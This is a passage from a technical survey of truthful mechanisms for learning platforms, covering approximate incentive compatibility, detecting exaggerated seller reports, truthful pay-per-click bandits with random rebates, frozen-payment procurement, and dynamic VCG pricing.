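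Chen and colleagues' ε is a total over T rounds, so dividing it by T gives the average gain per round. As T grows, the total can rise while the average falls. If ε is √T, a lie can gain a seller ten times as many recommendations in a million rounds as in 10,000, but only a tenth as many per round. A seller who must pay someone a fixed fee to work out a profitable lie will care about the total, so a longer run can make lying more attractive even though the mechanism looks closer to truthful per round. Since no seller can get more than T recommendations, every mechanism satisfies the definition with ε equal to T. The analysis in *COBRA* shows that when other sellers' records contain no information about a seller's item, one exaggerating seller can gain a number of selections proportional to T, so the guarantee no longer usefully limits the gain from lying.

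A proof that honesty is an approximate equilibrium does not show that the learner does well in every equilibrium. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove both for a mechanism that excludes sellers whose results fall too far short of their claims. When the platform knows the weights θ* that turn features into expected rewards, honesty is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and regret under honest reporting is at most 1/T. In every exact Nash equilibrium, regret is at most of order K²√(KT), where K is the number of sellers. Honesty may not be an exact equilibrium, because a seller might still gain up to ε by lying. If sellers optimise fully and end up lying a little, only the K²√(KT) bound applies, and with five sellers the factor K²√K is already about 56. Neither regret bound covers sellers who lie and accept a result close to their best.

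Li and Zhong prove only the second kind of guarantee for their hiring platform. In any Nash equilibrium, the probability of choosing a candidate well below the best falls exponentially with the number of interviews, and the candidates' profiles need not be honest.

### What a small ε does not promise

When ε is small, agents have little to gain by lying, but they may still lie, and their lies can do a lot of harm. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) studies a buyer who may make any report that gives a result within ε of the best available. Suppose a seller asks the buyer for their value and sells at 50 if the reported value is at least 50. A buyer who values the item at 50.01 loses only 0.01 by reporting 49, but the seller loses a sale worth 50.

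Balseiro and colleagues assume that the buyer picks whichever good-enough report is best for the seller. Even then, a small ε changes revenue by more than ε. In the standard case, where revenue varies smoothly around the best price, the best mechanism for such a buyer earns extra revenue of order ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is ten times ε when ε is 0.001 and a hundred times ε at 0.000001. Buyers who choose reports less favorable to the seller could lower revenue instead, as in the example.

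Kandasamy and colleagues consider it reasonable in many applications to assume that agents will be honest if they gain only a negligible amount by lying, especially if they do not know their own values. This assumption is plausible for a company that reports a cloud service's performance through an automated feed, but less so for sellers who hire search-ranking specialists. In simulations by Kleine Buening and colleagues, sellers who adjusted by trial and error kept falsifying their descriptions under an approximately truthful mechanism, although the mechanism limited this to a minor effect on which items the platform chose.

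### Why a single lie is hard to punish

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue informally that their platform cannot have both exact truthfulness and low regret, because a learner with low regret has to respond to reports. Suppose seller A's item is better by 0.5 for half of users, seller B's is better by 0.5 for the other half, and only the sellers can tell which kind of user has arrived. A platform that ignored their reports would recommend the wrong item half the time and lose 0.25 per round on average, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

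This step depends on the best item differing from user to user. If one item were best for everyone, the platform could ignore the descriptions, run UCB on each seller's record of customer satisfaction and keep regret near √T. Sellers would then have no reason to write false descriptions.

If the platform responds to reports, then in at least one round a seller could raise its chance of selection by changing its report. For example, if the platform picks the highest claimed value, a seller whose item is worth 0.4 to the current user can beat an honest rival at 0.5 by claiming 0.51. The seller's honesty then depends on whether the platform can make it regret the false claim afterwards.

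The platform's only evidence about a seller's claim is the outcome, which is noisy. Suppose a seller claims that an item has a 0.9 chance of satisfying the user, when the true chance is 0.4. The item disappoints the user with probability 0.6, but an honestly reported 0.9 item also disappoints one user in ten. If the platform expelled sellers at the first disappointment, an honest seller of 0.9 items would last ten selections on average. The platform would soon lose its best sellers and its regret would rise, so it has to wait for more evidence.

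Hoeffding's inequality shows how much evidence is enough. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls at least s below its expected value is at most exp(−2ns²), and the same limit applies above it. Suppose a seller exaggerates by δ every time, and the platform flags any seller whose average reward is more than δ/2 below its average claim. The platform makes a mistake only if luck moves an average by at least δ/2. The probability of flagging an honest seller is therefore at most exp(−nδ²/2), and so is the probability of missing the exaggerator. To bring both down to 1 percent, the platform needs

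n = 2 ln(100) / δ² ≈ 9.2 / δ².

| Size of the exaggeration, δ | Selections needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 37 |
| 0.2 | about 230 |
| 0.1 | about 920 |
| 0.05 | about 3,700 |
| 0.01 | about 92,000 |

Detecting an exaggeration of size δ takes on the order of 1/δ² noisy rewards, so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed. A better test could reduce the constant but not the order, because the average of n noisy rewards is uncertain by about 1/√n.

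A seller who lies only once is much harder to catch. Suppose the platform has recommended a seller 1,000 times, and the seller exaggerated by 0.5 in one of those rounds. Its expected total reward is then 0.5 below the total it claimed. If half the users are satisfied, chance typically moves the total by about 16, so the shortfall is about 3 percent of the normal variation.

The platform also repeats its check throughout the run, so it needs a stricter standard than 1 percent. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow a seller's total reward to fall short of its claims by 2√(n ln T) after n selections in a run of T rounds. An honest seller then has a probability of at most 1/T² of being expelled by mistake, which is one in 100 million for 10,000 rounds. This standard leaves a wide margin. In a run of that length, the platform accepts a shortfall of 61 after 100 selections, or 0.61 per selection,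 and 607 after 10,000, or 0.06 per selection. A seller who never has the best item but always exaggerates by 0.1 can expect about 3,700 selections before the shortfall exceeds the margin, which is more than a third of all recommendations. In a run of a million rounds, the figure is about 5,500, or half a percent.

A seller who often deserves to be chosen can hide more exaggeration, because the selections it earns honestly also widen the margin. Over T rounds it can hide a total exaggeration of order √T, which is why ε is of that order in Kleine Buening and colleagues' result.

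### A conjecture and its limits

In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, no money changes hands. They conjecture, but do not prove, that if rewards are noisy or the platform does not know θ*, honesty cannot be an exact Nash equilibrium under any algorithm with vanishing average regret. They think a single lie, or a fixed number of lies, would be statistically insignificant. A rigorous argument is difficult, they write, because the algorithm and the sellers' equilibrium strategies depend on each other in intricate ways.

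As of late 2026, no one seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. Later algorithms for similar problems do not settle it. *COBRA* achieves only approximate truthfulness, under conditions on the other sellers' data, and Li and Zhong do not try to make sellers truthful. In their work on clickbait, Kleine Buening and colleagues say their results are approximate for similar reasons: the platform has to learn what sellers are doing while it gives them incentives, and it cannot pay them.

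The conjecture is specific to this model. Payments can restore exact truthfulness despite noise. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use bonuses at the end of the run. One of Chen and colleagues' mechanisms first explores without regard to the bids, then fixes the value estimates it uses for selections and prices. In Hu and Duan's model, a hospital obtains exact honesty without payments from patients who each visit once. It removes in advance any gain from lying, so it never has to punish a lie. Their proof of low regret covers two possible patient descriptions and normally distributed noise. Truthfulness can also fail without noise, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting shows.

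### Removing the noise

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that exact truthfulness is possible without noise, as we would expect if noise is what protects liars. Suppose the platform knows θ* and, after each recommendation, sees exactly what the item was worth to the user. The mechanism has three rules.

1. Until the last K + 1 rounds, recommend the item with the highest claimed value among the remaining sellers.
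2. After every recommendation, expel the seller for good if the claimed and observed values differ at all.
3. In the last K + 1 rounds, hold a lottery by choosing one of the remaining sellers at random each time.

With three sellers, the lottery lasts four rounds. An honest seller remains until the end and has at least a one-in-three chance in each lottery round, so it expects at least 4/3 selections from the lottery. A seller who exaggerates to win an earlier round gains one selection but is then removed and loses those expected selections. It is worse off by at least 1/3 of a selection on average, even if it would not have won another round before the lottery. With only three lottery rounds, an honest seller might expect exactly one selection and lying would break even, so the lottery needs K + 1 rounds. Lying during the lottery cannot help, because the platform ignores claims when it chooses.

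No seller wants to exaggerate to get recommended, so the platform recommends the best item in every round before the lottery. With K sellers, its regret is at most K + 1, so three sellers give a bound of 4 whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million.

Kleine Buening and colleagues go further, claiming that honesty is best whatever the other sellers do, but their proof considers only exaggeration. Suppose seller A has the best item in every round, and B and C exaggerate slightly, but not enough to overtake A, until the lottery, when they report honestly. If A is honest, neither rival wins a round before the lottery, so the platform never catches them and A expects 4/3 lottery selections. A can instead understate its value in two rounds, letting each rival win once and be expelled. A loses two selections but gets all four lottery rounds, for an expected net gain of 2/3 of a selection.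 Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy in this mechanism, although it is an exact Nash equilibrium.

The mechanism fails when outcomes are noisy. If users are either satisfied or not, the observed value is always 1 or 0, so an honest claim of 0.6 never matches it. The platform would expel a seller who made that claim the first time it selected them. To keep honest sellers, it has to tolerate some mismatch, which also lets sellers tell small enough lies without being punished.

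Not knowing the true weights θ* causes a similar problem, because the platform cannot compute the reward that a seller's description predicts and so cannot tell whether the seller delivered it. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that any combination of descriptions and rewards can then seem plausible. A seller could even mislead a platform that is estimating θ* by changing its description in a way that leaves its predicted reward under θ* unchanged.

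### Two items that produce the same data

Some lies can't be detected however much data the platform collects. Suppose an item is worth 1 to a random half of users and 0 to the rest, but its seller always reports 1/2. The item's rewards are independent coin flips, exactly as they would be if the seller were honest and the item satisfied every user with probability 1/2.

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' original version, the first item is worth 0 and 1 in alternate rounds. This makes the two situations slightly different, although they call them identical, because a platform that looked at the order of the rewards would notice the strict alternation. If the two kinds of user arrive at random instead, no test can separate the two items.

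The random version supports a stronger conclusion than Kleine Buening and colleagues draw from their example. Suppose an honest rival is worth 1/4 to everyone, and take any algorithm that has low regret when sellers are honest.

1. If the item is worth 1/2 to everyone and the seller says so, the algorithm must recommend it in almost all T rounds, because the rival is worth only 1/4.
2. If the item is worth 0 or 1 at random and the seller reports the true value each time, the algorithm must recommend it in about T/2 rounds.
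3. If the seller in the second case switches to reporting 1/2 every time, the algorithm receives the same data as in the first case, so it recommends the item in almost all T rounds.

The lie gains the seller about T/2 recommendations, or 5,000 in a run of 10,000. If sellers may understate their value to some users, no algorithm with low regret under honest reporting can make honesty even an approximate equilibrium with ε growing more slowly than T. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume in their theorems that sellers never understate, and they call this assumption intuitive. It is intuitive for a single round, but here a seller loses nothing by understating its value to the users its item suits, and doing so hides its exaggeration to the rest. They suggest that a platform could check for this too if it knew how variable honest rewards should be, though they expect technical difficulties.

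The conjecture is therefore most in doubt for sellers who can only exaggerate. The weakest step in the argument for it is the inference that a platform cannot deter a single lie because it cannot detect one. Deterrence only requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain from lying, and a platform can create an expected penalty without deciding whether anyone has lied.

Suppose the platform reserves some rounds and, after each recommendation, changes the seller's share of them by 12 × (reward − claimed value). For an honest seller, these changes average zero. A seller whose item is worth 0.4 must exaggerate by at least 0.1 to beat an honest rival at 0.5. For each recommendation it wins this way, it loses at least 1.2 reserved rounds on average, which is more than it gains.

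The scheme would fail if sellers could understate, because one with an item worth 0.9 could claim 0.6, still beat the rival and expect 3.6 extra rounds. Luck is a problem even if sellers cannot understate. Over 10,000 recommendations, it alone could typically move an honest seller's share by as much as 600 rounds, and a seller with no share left would have nothing more to lose from the penalty. Penalties of this kind do not refute the conjecture, but a proof would have to rule them out, and the published argument does not discuss them.

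### When low regret is itself an incentive

Low regret has so far been an obstacle to truthfulness, but *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) shows that it can also create good incentives, in a problem where the agents are the users. A platform recommends an action to each of T users in turn, and each user decides whether to follow the recommendation. The platform sometimes recommends an action mainly to learn about it, and a user who suspects this may prefer to choose for themselves. Much of the earlier work assumed that rewards do not change over time and that the users and the designer share prior beliefs about those rewards. The paper needs neither assumption, and its designer does not have to know what any user believes.

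The proof uses swap regret. For each action a, this measures how much better users would have done if, in every round where the platform recommended a, they had taken the best single replacement b instead. Swap regret is the sum of these improvements over all recommended actions. A user who has just been recommended a faces nearly the same question, which is whether b would be better given that recommendation, but the user cares about one round and swap regret covers many.

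Uncertainty about the user's place in the queue removes this difference. If a user does not know how many others came before, their expected gain from choosing b is itself an average over rounds, weighted by where they think they might be. Let R be the swap regret per round with the same weights, and let P(a) be the probability, in the user's eyes, of receiving recommendation a. If the other users follow their recommendations, then

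expected gain from disobeying recommendation a ≤ R / P(a).

If R is 0.01 and the user expects the algorithm to recommend a with probability 0.2, the user gains at most 0.05 by disobeying. If the probability is only 0.002, the limit is 5, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore assume that each user gives every action a reasonable chance of being the best by a clear margin. The user then expects a low-regret algorithm to recommend each action often enough to keep this limit small. Users must also believe that rewards change slowly. Under these conditions, following the advice is an approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the version of an ε-Nash equilibrium in which agents act on their own beliefs. Each user decides only once, so ε limits the gain from that one decision, and small gains cannot add up over time.

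Users must be uncertain of their position in the sequence over a window longer than about √T positions. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the published bound on average regret with a million users and two actions is about 0.05 for a window of 100,000 positions. For a window of 5,000, the bound is above 1 and so gives no guarantee, although a platform that expected short windows could tune the algorithm to them and do better. The requirement seems mild for a large website, where customers may know the time of day but not how many people the system has already served.

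This result does not help with sellers who misreport. In Ramalingam and colleagues' model, regret measures a loss in the reward that users want, so users gain little by ignoring an algorithm with low regret. But sellers want to be recommended whether or not the user is satisfied. LinUCB has low regret when sellers are honest, but in equilibrium every seller sends it the most flattering description they can.

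## Payments that keep bids truthful while the platform learns

An advertiser on a pay-per-click platform usually knows what a click is worth, but at the start nobody knows how often users will click on its ad. Suppose each advertiser bids once for the whole run, and the platform shows one ad per round and watches for clicks. The advertiser can then lie only about the value of a click, because the platform observes everything else. This setting is easier than one where agents don't know their own values, which Kandasamy and colleagues study, or one where a seller repeatedly sets prices for the same patient buyer.

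If the platform knew every ad's click-rate, a second-price rule would keep bids truthful. The platform would show the ad with the highest product of bid and click-rate, and charge its advertiser, for each click, the lowest bid that would still have won.

### How a bid changes the evidence

Suppose a click is worth 1 to advertiser A, and advertiser B bids 1. The platform knows that users click on A's ad half the time. B's true click rate is 0.2, but the platform has rarely shown B's ad and uses UCB, so its optimistic estimate is 0.4.

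If A bids 1, its score is 0.5, which beats B's 0.4 in every round, so the platform never shows B's ad again and never corrects its estimate for B. A pays 0.4/0.5 = 0.80 per click and keeps 0.20, which comes to 0.10 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

If A bids 0.70 instead, its score is only 0.35. The platform shows B's ad until B's optimistic estimate falls to 0.35. If that takes 500 rounds, A wins the other 9,500, pays 0.70 per click and keeps 0.15 per round, for a total of 1,425. As in the daily machine-hour sale, a low bid lowers the bidder's later prices, here by changing which ad the platform tries.

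A payment that keeps A honest has to take the whole run into account. By a standard result in auction theory, due to Myerson in 1981 and extended by Archer and Tardos in 2001, a mechanism of this kind is truthful under two conditions. Raising a bid must never reduce the advertiser's clicks, and an advertiser who bids b must pay

P(b) = b × C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx,

where C(x) is the number of clicks it would have received by bidding x while the other bids stayed the same. (The formula assumes that an advertiser to whom clicks are worth nothing pays nothing.) In the machine-hour auction, user A gets one hour if it bids more than 6 and none otherwise, so a bid of 9 costs 9 − 3 = 6, as before.

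The learning platform cannot always compute this payment. To calculate A's payment for a bid of 1, it needs the number of clicks A would have received by bidding 0.70. That number depends on how users would have responded to B's ad in rounds when the platform did not show it.

### Exploration that ignores bids

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) prove in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* that these missing clicks severely limit what a truthful platform can do. They require honest bidding to be optimal for every possible sequence of clicks, so that no advertiser regrets it afterwards. Their main argument for two advertisers is as follows.

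1. Call a round influential if a click in that round can change which ad the platform shows later.
2. Suppose that in some influential round the platform shows B's ad if A bids low and A's ad if A bids high.
3. Compare two click sequences that differ only in whether users would have clicked on B's ad in that round. If A bids low, the difference changes how many clicks A gets later. The correct payment for A's high bid includes those clicks through the integral, so it differs between the two sequences.
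4. If A bids high, the platform does not show B's ad in that round and sees the same data in both cases. It must therefore charge A the same amount, which is wrong in at least one of them.

The full proof also shows that the effects at different low bids cannot cancel out. The platform must therefore ignore bids in a given choice whenever it will use the resulting clicks to make later choices.

The result covers deterministic mechanisms that charge nothing to an advertiser with no value for clicks. Small changes in a bid must usually leave the choice of ad unchanged, and multiplying all bids by the same number must never change it. With three or more advertisers, the proof also assumes that changing one advertiser's bid cannot move a round between two others. Babaioff and colleagues left open whether the same loss is unavoidable without that assumption.

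Bids can easily affect the exploration phase without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues point to a 2026 auction by Patra and colleagues for choosing among language model providers. The auction forces exploration only of providers that are still active, and which providers are active depends on their bids. Chen and colleagues conclude that the published proof does not establish exact truthfulness, although the auction may still be approximately truthful.

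### What blind exploration costs

Suppose the platform explores for N rounds without looking at the bids. Each of these rounds can lose a constant amount, because the platform may be showing an ad whose owner values clicks very little. After N rounds, its estimates of click-rates are off by about 1/√N, and it can lose about that much in each remaining round. Ignoring constants, regret is

N + T/√N,

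which is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3). With a million rounds, this means exploring for about 10,000 rounds and losing about 10,000 more through wrong choices afterwards.

UCB avoids most of this loss because it takes bids into account. It soon stops showing ads that are clearly worse and spends most of its trials on ads nearly as good as the best, where a mistake loses little. Its regret is of order √T, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. The difference is larger when one ad is better by a clear margin, because UCB's regret is then only of order ln T. A platform that ignores bids when it explores, and has worst-case regret of order T^(2/3), still loses almost that much in this easier case.

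The lower bound in the 2008 paper shows that no mechanism with bid-blind exploration can improve on T^(2/3) regret. A mechanism that explores too little cannot distinguish a click-rate of 0.50 from one of 0.51, which takes on the order of 10,000 observations. If it explores more than that, the exploration itself causes too much regret for some bids.

A simple two-phase mechanism achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It first shows all the ads in rotation for a fixed number of rounds, free of charge. It then multiplies each ad's click count by its owner's bid and gives all the remaining rounds to the ad with the highest product. Suppose A's ad gets 3,150 clicks in the exploration phase, B's gets 1,260, and both advertisers bid 1. A wins and pays 1,260/3,150 = 0.40 per click. A's bid could not affect either count, so A has no reason to lie, even if bad luck during exploration leads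 the platform to choose the wrong ad.

Devanur and Kakade (2009) independently found the same rate for revenue in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*. They compare the platform's revenue with that of a second-price auction that knows the click-rates, which would earn 0.2 per round from A and B. For two bidders, any truthful auction that ignores the scale of the bids can fall short of this by an amount of order T^(2/3). The bound still holds if the auction has a small constant probability of not being truthful. The "price of truthfulness" in their title is the ratio of T^(2/3) to √T, which is T^(1/6), or a factor of ten over a million rounds.

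### Random payments

In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) get back to √T regret by using random rebates that are correct on average instead of computing the payment.

In the machine-hour auction, for example, user A bids 9 and wins. The seller charges A 9, draws a random number between 0 and 9, and refunds the 9 if a bid equal to that number would also have won. Any bid above 6 wins, so A has a one-in-three chance of the refund and pays 6 on average. The seller doesn't have to compute the integral, but it does have to run the auction again with the random bid. A platform that is learning from clicks can't rerun the auction, because it would need to show different ads to the same users.

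The 2010 mechanism therefore uses the random bid in the only run there is:

1. For each advertiser, keep the bid with probability 1 − μ, and otherwise replace it with a random lower one.
2. Run the learning algorithm once, using these bids.
3. Charge each advertiser its original bid for every click it received. If step 1 lowered its bid, also pay it a rebate of 1/μ times that charge.

The rebate is rare, so dividing it by μ gives it the right average. Replacing bids also changes the expected number of clicks for each bid, so the random bids must come from a specific distribution, which is close to uniform when μ is small. If bids are at most 1, the replacements lower total welfare by at most μ × n × T for n advertisers. Setting μ = 1/T limits this loss to n, so regret is essentially that of the learning algorithm.

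The learning algorithm must still never give an advertiser fewer clicks for a higher bid. UCB satisfies this on average but not for every click sequence. Suppose there are two rounds, and users would ignore whichever ad is shown in the first and click on whichever is shown in the second. The advertiser that wins the first round gets no click, so its estimated click rate falls and it loses the second round. If it had bid less, it would have lost the first round, won the second, and received a click.

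Babaioff and colleagues' 2010 paper therefore introduces NewCB, a version of active arm elimination in which the platform learns only from an ad's own turns in the rotation. Once it eliminates an ad, it gives that ad's turns to one of the remaining advertisers but ignores the resulting clicks. An advertiser who raises its bid then never loses a round it would otherwise have won, whatever users click. NewCB is deterministic and has regret of about √T, which confirms that the obstacle in the 2008 paper was the missing data needed to calculate payments. If the platform adds random rebates, bidding truthfully is optimal on average over the platform's random draws, for every click sequence.

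The payments vary enormously. Suppose A bids 1, gets 500,000 clicks in a million rounds, and would have won almost every round with any bid above 0.40. The correct payment is 200,000. With μ = 1/T, A almost always pays 500,000, but with a probability of about 0.6 in a million it instead receives a rebate of 500 billion. The standard deviation of its payment is nearly 400 million. Setting μ to 1/√T, or one in a thousand, keeps regret at order √T and reduces the rebate to 500 million, but the standard deviation is still about 12 million.

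The platform bears the risk of paying these rebates, since an honest advertiser never pays more than its clicks are worth to it. But the advertiser pays exactly what its clicks are worth unless the platform has lowered its bid, so its whole expected profit comes from the rare rebate. Although the mechanism is truthful in expectation, an advertiser that ignores one-in-a-million events, or doubts that the platform would pay out 500 billion, will treat it as an auction in which the winner pays its own bid, and will bid less than its value.

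Babaioff and colleagues suggest that a platform could spread the risk over many independent auctions. They also report a proof by Wilkens and Sivan that no general method of this kind, applied to every suitable learning algorithm, can achieve a better worst-case trade-off between welfare and variation in payments. A method designed for one algorithm might still do better.

### Learning whom to buy from

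Chen and colleagues study the same problem for a platform that buys services, such as an electricity operator that pays suppliers for reserve power. Each of n producers has a private cost between 0 and 1 and submits one asking price for all T rounds. In each round the platform observes one of g contexts, such as the weather or the load on the grid, and buys from one producer or none. It then observes a noisy measure of the purchase's value. The platform has to learn the average value, which depends on both the producer and the context.

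If the platform knew these values, it would buy from the producer with the largest difference between value and asking price, unless every difference was negative. It would pay the highest price that producer could have asked and still been chosen. In one context of the example Chen and colleagues use to test their mechanisms, three producers offer values of 0.55, 0.90 and 0.46 at costs of 0.25, 0.17 and 0.22. If they ask for their costs, the differences are 0.30, 0.73 and 0.24, so the second producer wins. It receives 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and makes a profit of 0.43.

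The first mechanism, explore-then-commit, ignores asking prices for about (ng)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rounds and pays 1 for each purchase, which covers any producer's cost. It then fixes its value estimates and uses them for all later choices and payments. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and regret is of order T^(2/3) if exploration covers every producer in every context often enough. Regret here measures lost surplus, not payments, so a platform with a limited budget should count the exploration payments separately.

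The second mechanism, frozen-payment UCB, explores blindly for only about √T rounds. It fixes the estimates that determine payments but continues to update those it uses to choose producers. If producers set honest asking prices, its regret is of order √T.

A producer's asking price cannot change what it is paid per sale, but it can still change how often the producer sells. Suppose a producer with no rivals offers a service worth 0.50, and the platform's frozen estimate is 0.53, so the platform pays 0.53 per purchase. If the producer's cost is 0.51, an honest producer soon stops selling, because the platform learns that the service is worth less than it costs. By asking for 0.45, the producer can keep selling and make 0.02 per round. If the frozen estimate were 0.47 and the cost 0.49, the platform would keep buying from an honest producer, who would lose 0.02 per round. Frozen-payment UCB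 therefore guarantees individual rationality only approximately.

After about √T exploratory rounds, the error in the frozen prices is of order T^(−1/4). Chen and colleagues prove that the producer's gain from lying is at most of this order per round, or T^(3/4) in total. They assume that when the producer is honest, the best option in every context beats the next best by a margin of at least order T^(−3/8). "Buy nothing" counts as an option, and rivals' asking prices affect the margin, so a rival whose offer creates a near-tie can remove the guarantee.

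They argue that such near-ties are rare if costs and values vary smoothly. But with three producers and three contexts, their formula for a million rounds requires a margin of about 0.07 times an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1 and differences in surplus are spread fairly evenly, their bound on the probability of a smaller margin exceeds 1, so it doesn't show that near-ties are rare over a million rounds. Competing suppliers with similar equipment may also have similar costs, which makes near-ties more likely.

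When the margin is larger than the error in the frozen prices, the proof implies a much better result than the theorem states. The platform should then choose any producer that would profit at the frozen price, so such a producer gains by lying only in the few rounds when UCB would have made a mistake. Only producers close to the threshold, like the one with a cost of 0.51, can make large gains.

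### A limit on frozen payments

Chen and colleagues also show that their second mechanism cannot be improved much without a different kind of payment. Take any mechanism that bases its payments on M blind observations and then fixes them. Ignoring constants, the sum of its worst-case regret and the largest gain from lying is at least

M + T/√M.

The first term arises because each blind purchase can lose a constant amount. The second comes from comparing two producers whose costs lie just below and just above the true value of their service. The platform should buy only from the first, but its frozen price is wrong by about 1/√M. It must either treat the two alike and make the wrong decision about at least one, or treat them differently and give one of them a way to gain by imitating the other.

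Regret of order √T allows at most about √T blind observations, so a total gain of order T^(3/4) is unavoidable. This lower bound assumes the producer sees the results of exploration before it chooses its asking price. In the mechanism itself, producers commit to their prices beforehand and cannot know whether the frozen price will be too high or too low. They may therefore gain less, but the lower bound does not show how much less. It also does not cover random rebates.

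### Which mechanism a platform should prefer

The table gives the guarantees for a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of agents. "Balanced" means frozen-payment UCB with the exploration phase lengthened to order T^(2/3) rounds.

| Mechanism | Regret if agents are honest | Most a lie can gain in total | Per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explore-then-commit | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
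| Frozen-payment UCB | 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| Frozen-payment UCB, balanced | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Random rebates | 1,000 | 0 on average | 0 on average |

The balanced version is hard to justify on these figures, because explore-then-commit has the same order of regret and leaves producers nothing to gain by lying. The choice between explore-then-commit and the shorter version of frozen-payment UCB is less obvious. If producers are honest, the shorter version saves about 9,000 over a million rounds, or 0.009 per round. But if the producer with a cost of 0.51 and a value of 0.50 lies to win every sale, it wastes 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total, which is more than the saving.

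Chen and colleagues' simulations look more favorable to frozen-payment UCB. They use the three producers above in three contexts, and compare honest asking prices with dishonest ones found by a search over multiples of 0.1. The search could use the random outcomes of each simulation, which real producers would not know in advance. The table shows average regret over 40 runs.

| Rounds | Frozen-payment UCB, honest | Frozen-payment UCB, searched prices | Explore-then-commit, honest |
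| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 412 | 651 | 1,123 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

In the two shorter runs, dishonest prices sometimes do serious damage, although the averages of 805 and 651 have standard errors of 324 and 226. In the longer runs, dishonest prices make almost no difference, as expected when the best producer leads by at least 0.25 in every context. In a million-round run, frozen-payment UCB explores for 1,000 rounds, which almost always makes the frozen prices accurate enough that nobody is close to the threshold. The experiment therefore does not test the near-ties that make lying profitable.

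Explore-then-commit has large regret mainly because it explores for so long. Choosing a producer at random loses about 0.25 per round in this example, so about 20,800 rounds of exploration account for nearly all of the 5,235. If the mechanism had also explored for only 1,000 rounds, it would have lost about 250 and almost certainly chosen the right producer in every context afterwards. Its regret would have been less than half that of frozen-payment UCB, and it would have remained exactly truthful. A platform that knows its options are far apart can therefore shorten the exploration phase and keep exact truthfulness. The advantage of frozen-payment UCB is that the platform does not need to know this in advance.

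Explore-then-commit seems the better default for a market with a few expert suppliers and long contracts. An electricity producer can afford to hire someone to look for a lie worth thousands of rounds' revenue. Explore-then-commit makes that search pointless, and the platform loses only about 0.01 per round by using it. Frozen-payment UCB is more suitable when the agents are small, cannot see the exploration data and would struggle to work out whether they are near the threshold. Even then, as under any approximately truthful mechanism, some agents may lie for a small gain. Random rebates make sense only for a platform that runs enough auctions to average out the payments and whose advertisers trust it to pay the rebates.

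## Learning VCG prices when values are unknown

The advertisers and suppliers in these auctions know their own values or costs, and the advertising platform can see whether a user clicked. A company that rents computing capacity may not know what a faster service is worth until it has used one, and even then only the company can say how well the service worked for it. The provider then has to learn everyone's values from reports it cannot check, and it uses the same reports to decide who gets what and at what price.

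### The exact mechanism in a known environment

VCG extends to an MDP if the platform knows how its actions change the state and each agent can report its reward function, which gives the agent's value for every action in every state. Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, call this the Markov VCG mechanism. The platform picks the policy with the highest expected total of reported rewards over an episode, a fixed number of steps after which the process starts again. Each agent pays the loss its presence causes the others over the episode.

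Let V(π; r) be the expected total of rewards r under policy π, and V*(r) the highest total that any policy could reach. Let π* be the chosen policy and R₋ᵢ the reported rewards of everyone except agent i, including the platform's own. Agent i pays

pᵢ = V*(R₋ᵢ) − V(π*; R₋ᵢ).

Suppose an episode has two hours. Customer A has one heavy job, worth 9, which must run in the first hour or not at all. Customer B has light jobs worth 4 an hour, but A's job slows the machine so much that a light job run after it is worth only 1. Running A first gives a total of 9 + 1 = 10, and running B twice gives 8, so the provider runs A first. Without A, B would have had 8 instead of 1, so A pays 7 and keeps 2. B pays nothing, because A gets 9 with or without B.

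An auction held separately each hour would charge A only 4, B's loss in the first hour. It would also choose badly if A's job were worth 6, because A would still outbid B in the first hour and the total would be 7, while running B twice would give 8.

The proof for a single auction carries over to an MDP. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, give a short version. If rᵢ is agent i's true reward function, its utility is

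V(π*; rᵢ) − pᵢ = V(π*; rᵢ + R₋ᵢ) − V*(R₋ᵢ).

Each of the three steps can fail when the platform works from estimates.

1. Agent i cannot change the last term. But if the platform is learning, i's earlier reports may have influenced which actions it tried, and so what it knows about the others.
2. An honest report leads the platform to maximise the other term. But a learning platform maximises only an estimate of it, and an agent may gain by pushing it toward a different policy.
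3. An honest agent does not lose by taking part. But a learning platform may overestimate what the others could have had without agent i, and charge i more than it gained.

### Three kinds of regret

Kandasamy and colleagues study the version without states, in which a cloud provider serves n customers on one cluster. In each round the provider chooses a service level for every customer and sets prices. Traffic and machine failures make each customer's result noisy. At the end of the round the customer reports a result, which may be false. Customers who already know their values can instead submit them once, before the first round.

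The seller wants to match the outcome VCG would produce if all the values were known. Kandasamy and colleagues measure the shortfall, or regret, separately for total welfare, for the customers together and for the seller. Prices only move money between the customers and the seller, so the welfare regret is the sum of the other two. A seller who overcharges by 0.1 per round has negative regret at the customers' expense, so the overall measure, VCG regret, is the largest of the customers' regret, the seller's regret and n times the welfare regret.

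They prove that for any algorithm there are problems in which VCG regret is at least

(n − 1)^(4/3) × T^(2/3) / 50,

even if every customer is honest. For a million rounds this is 200 with two customers and about 3,700 with ten.

### Why good decisions leave prices unknown

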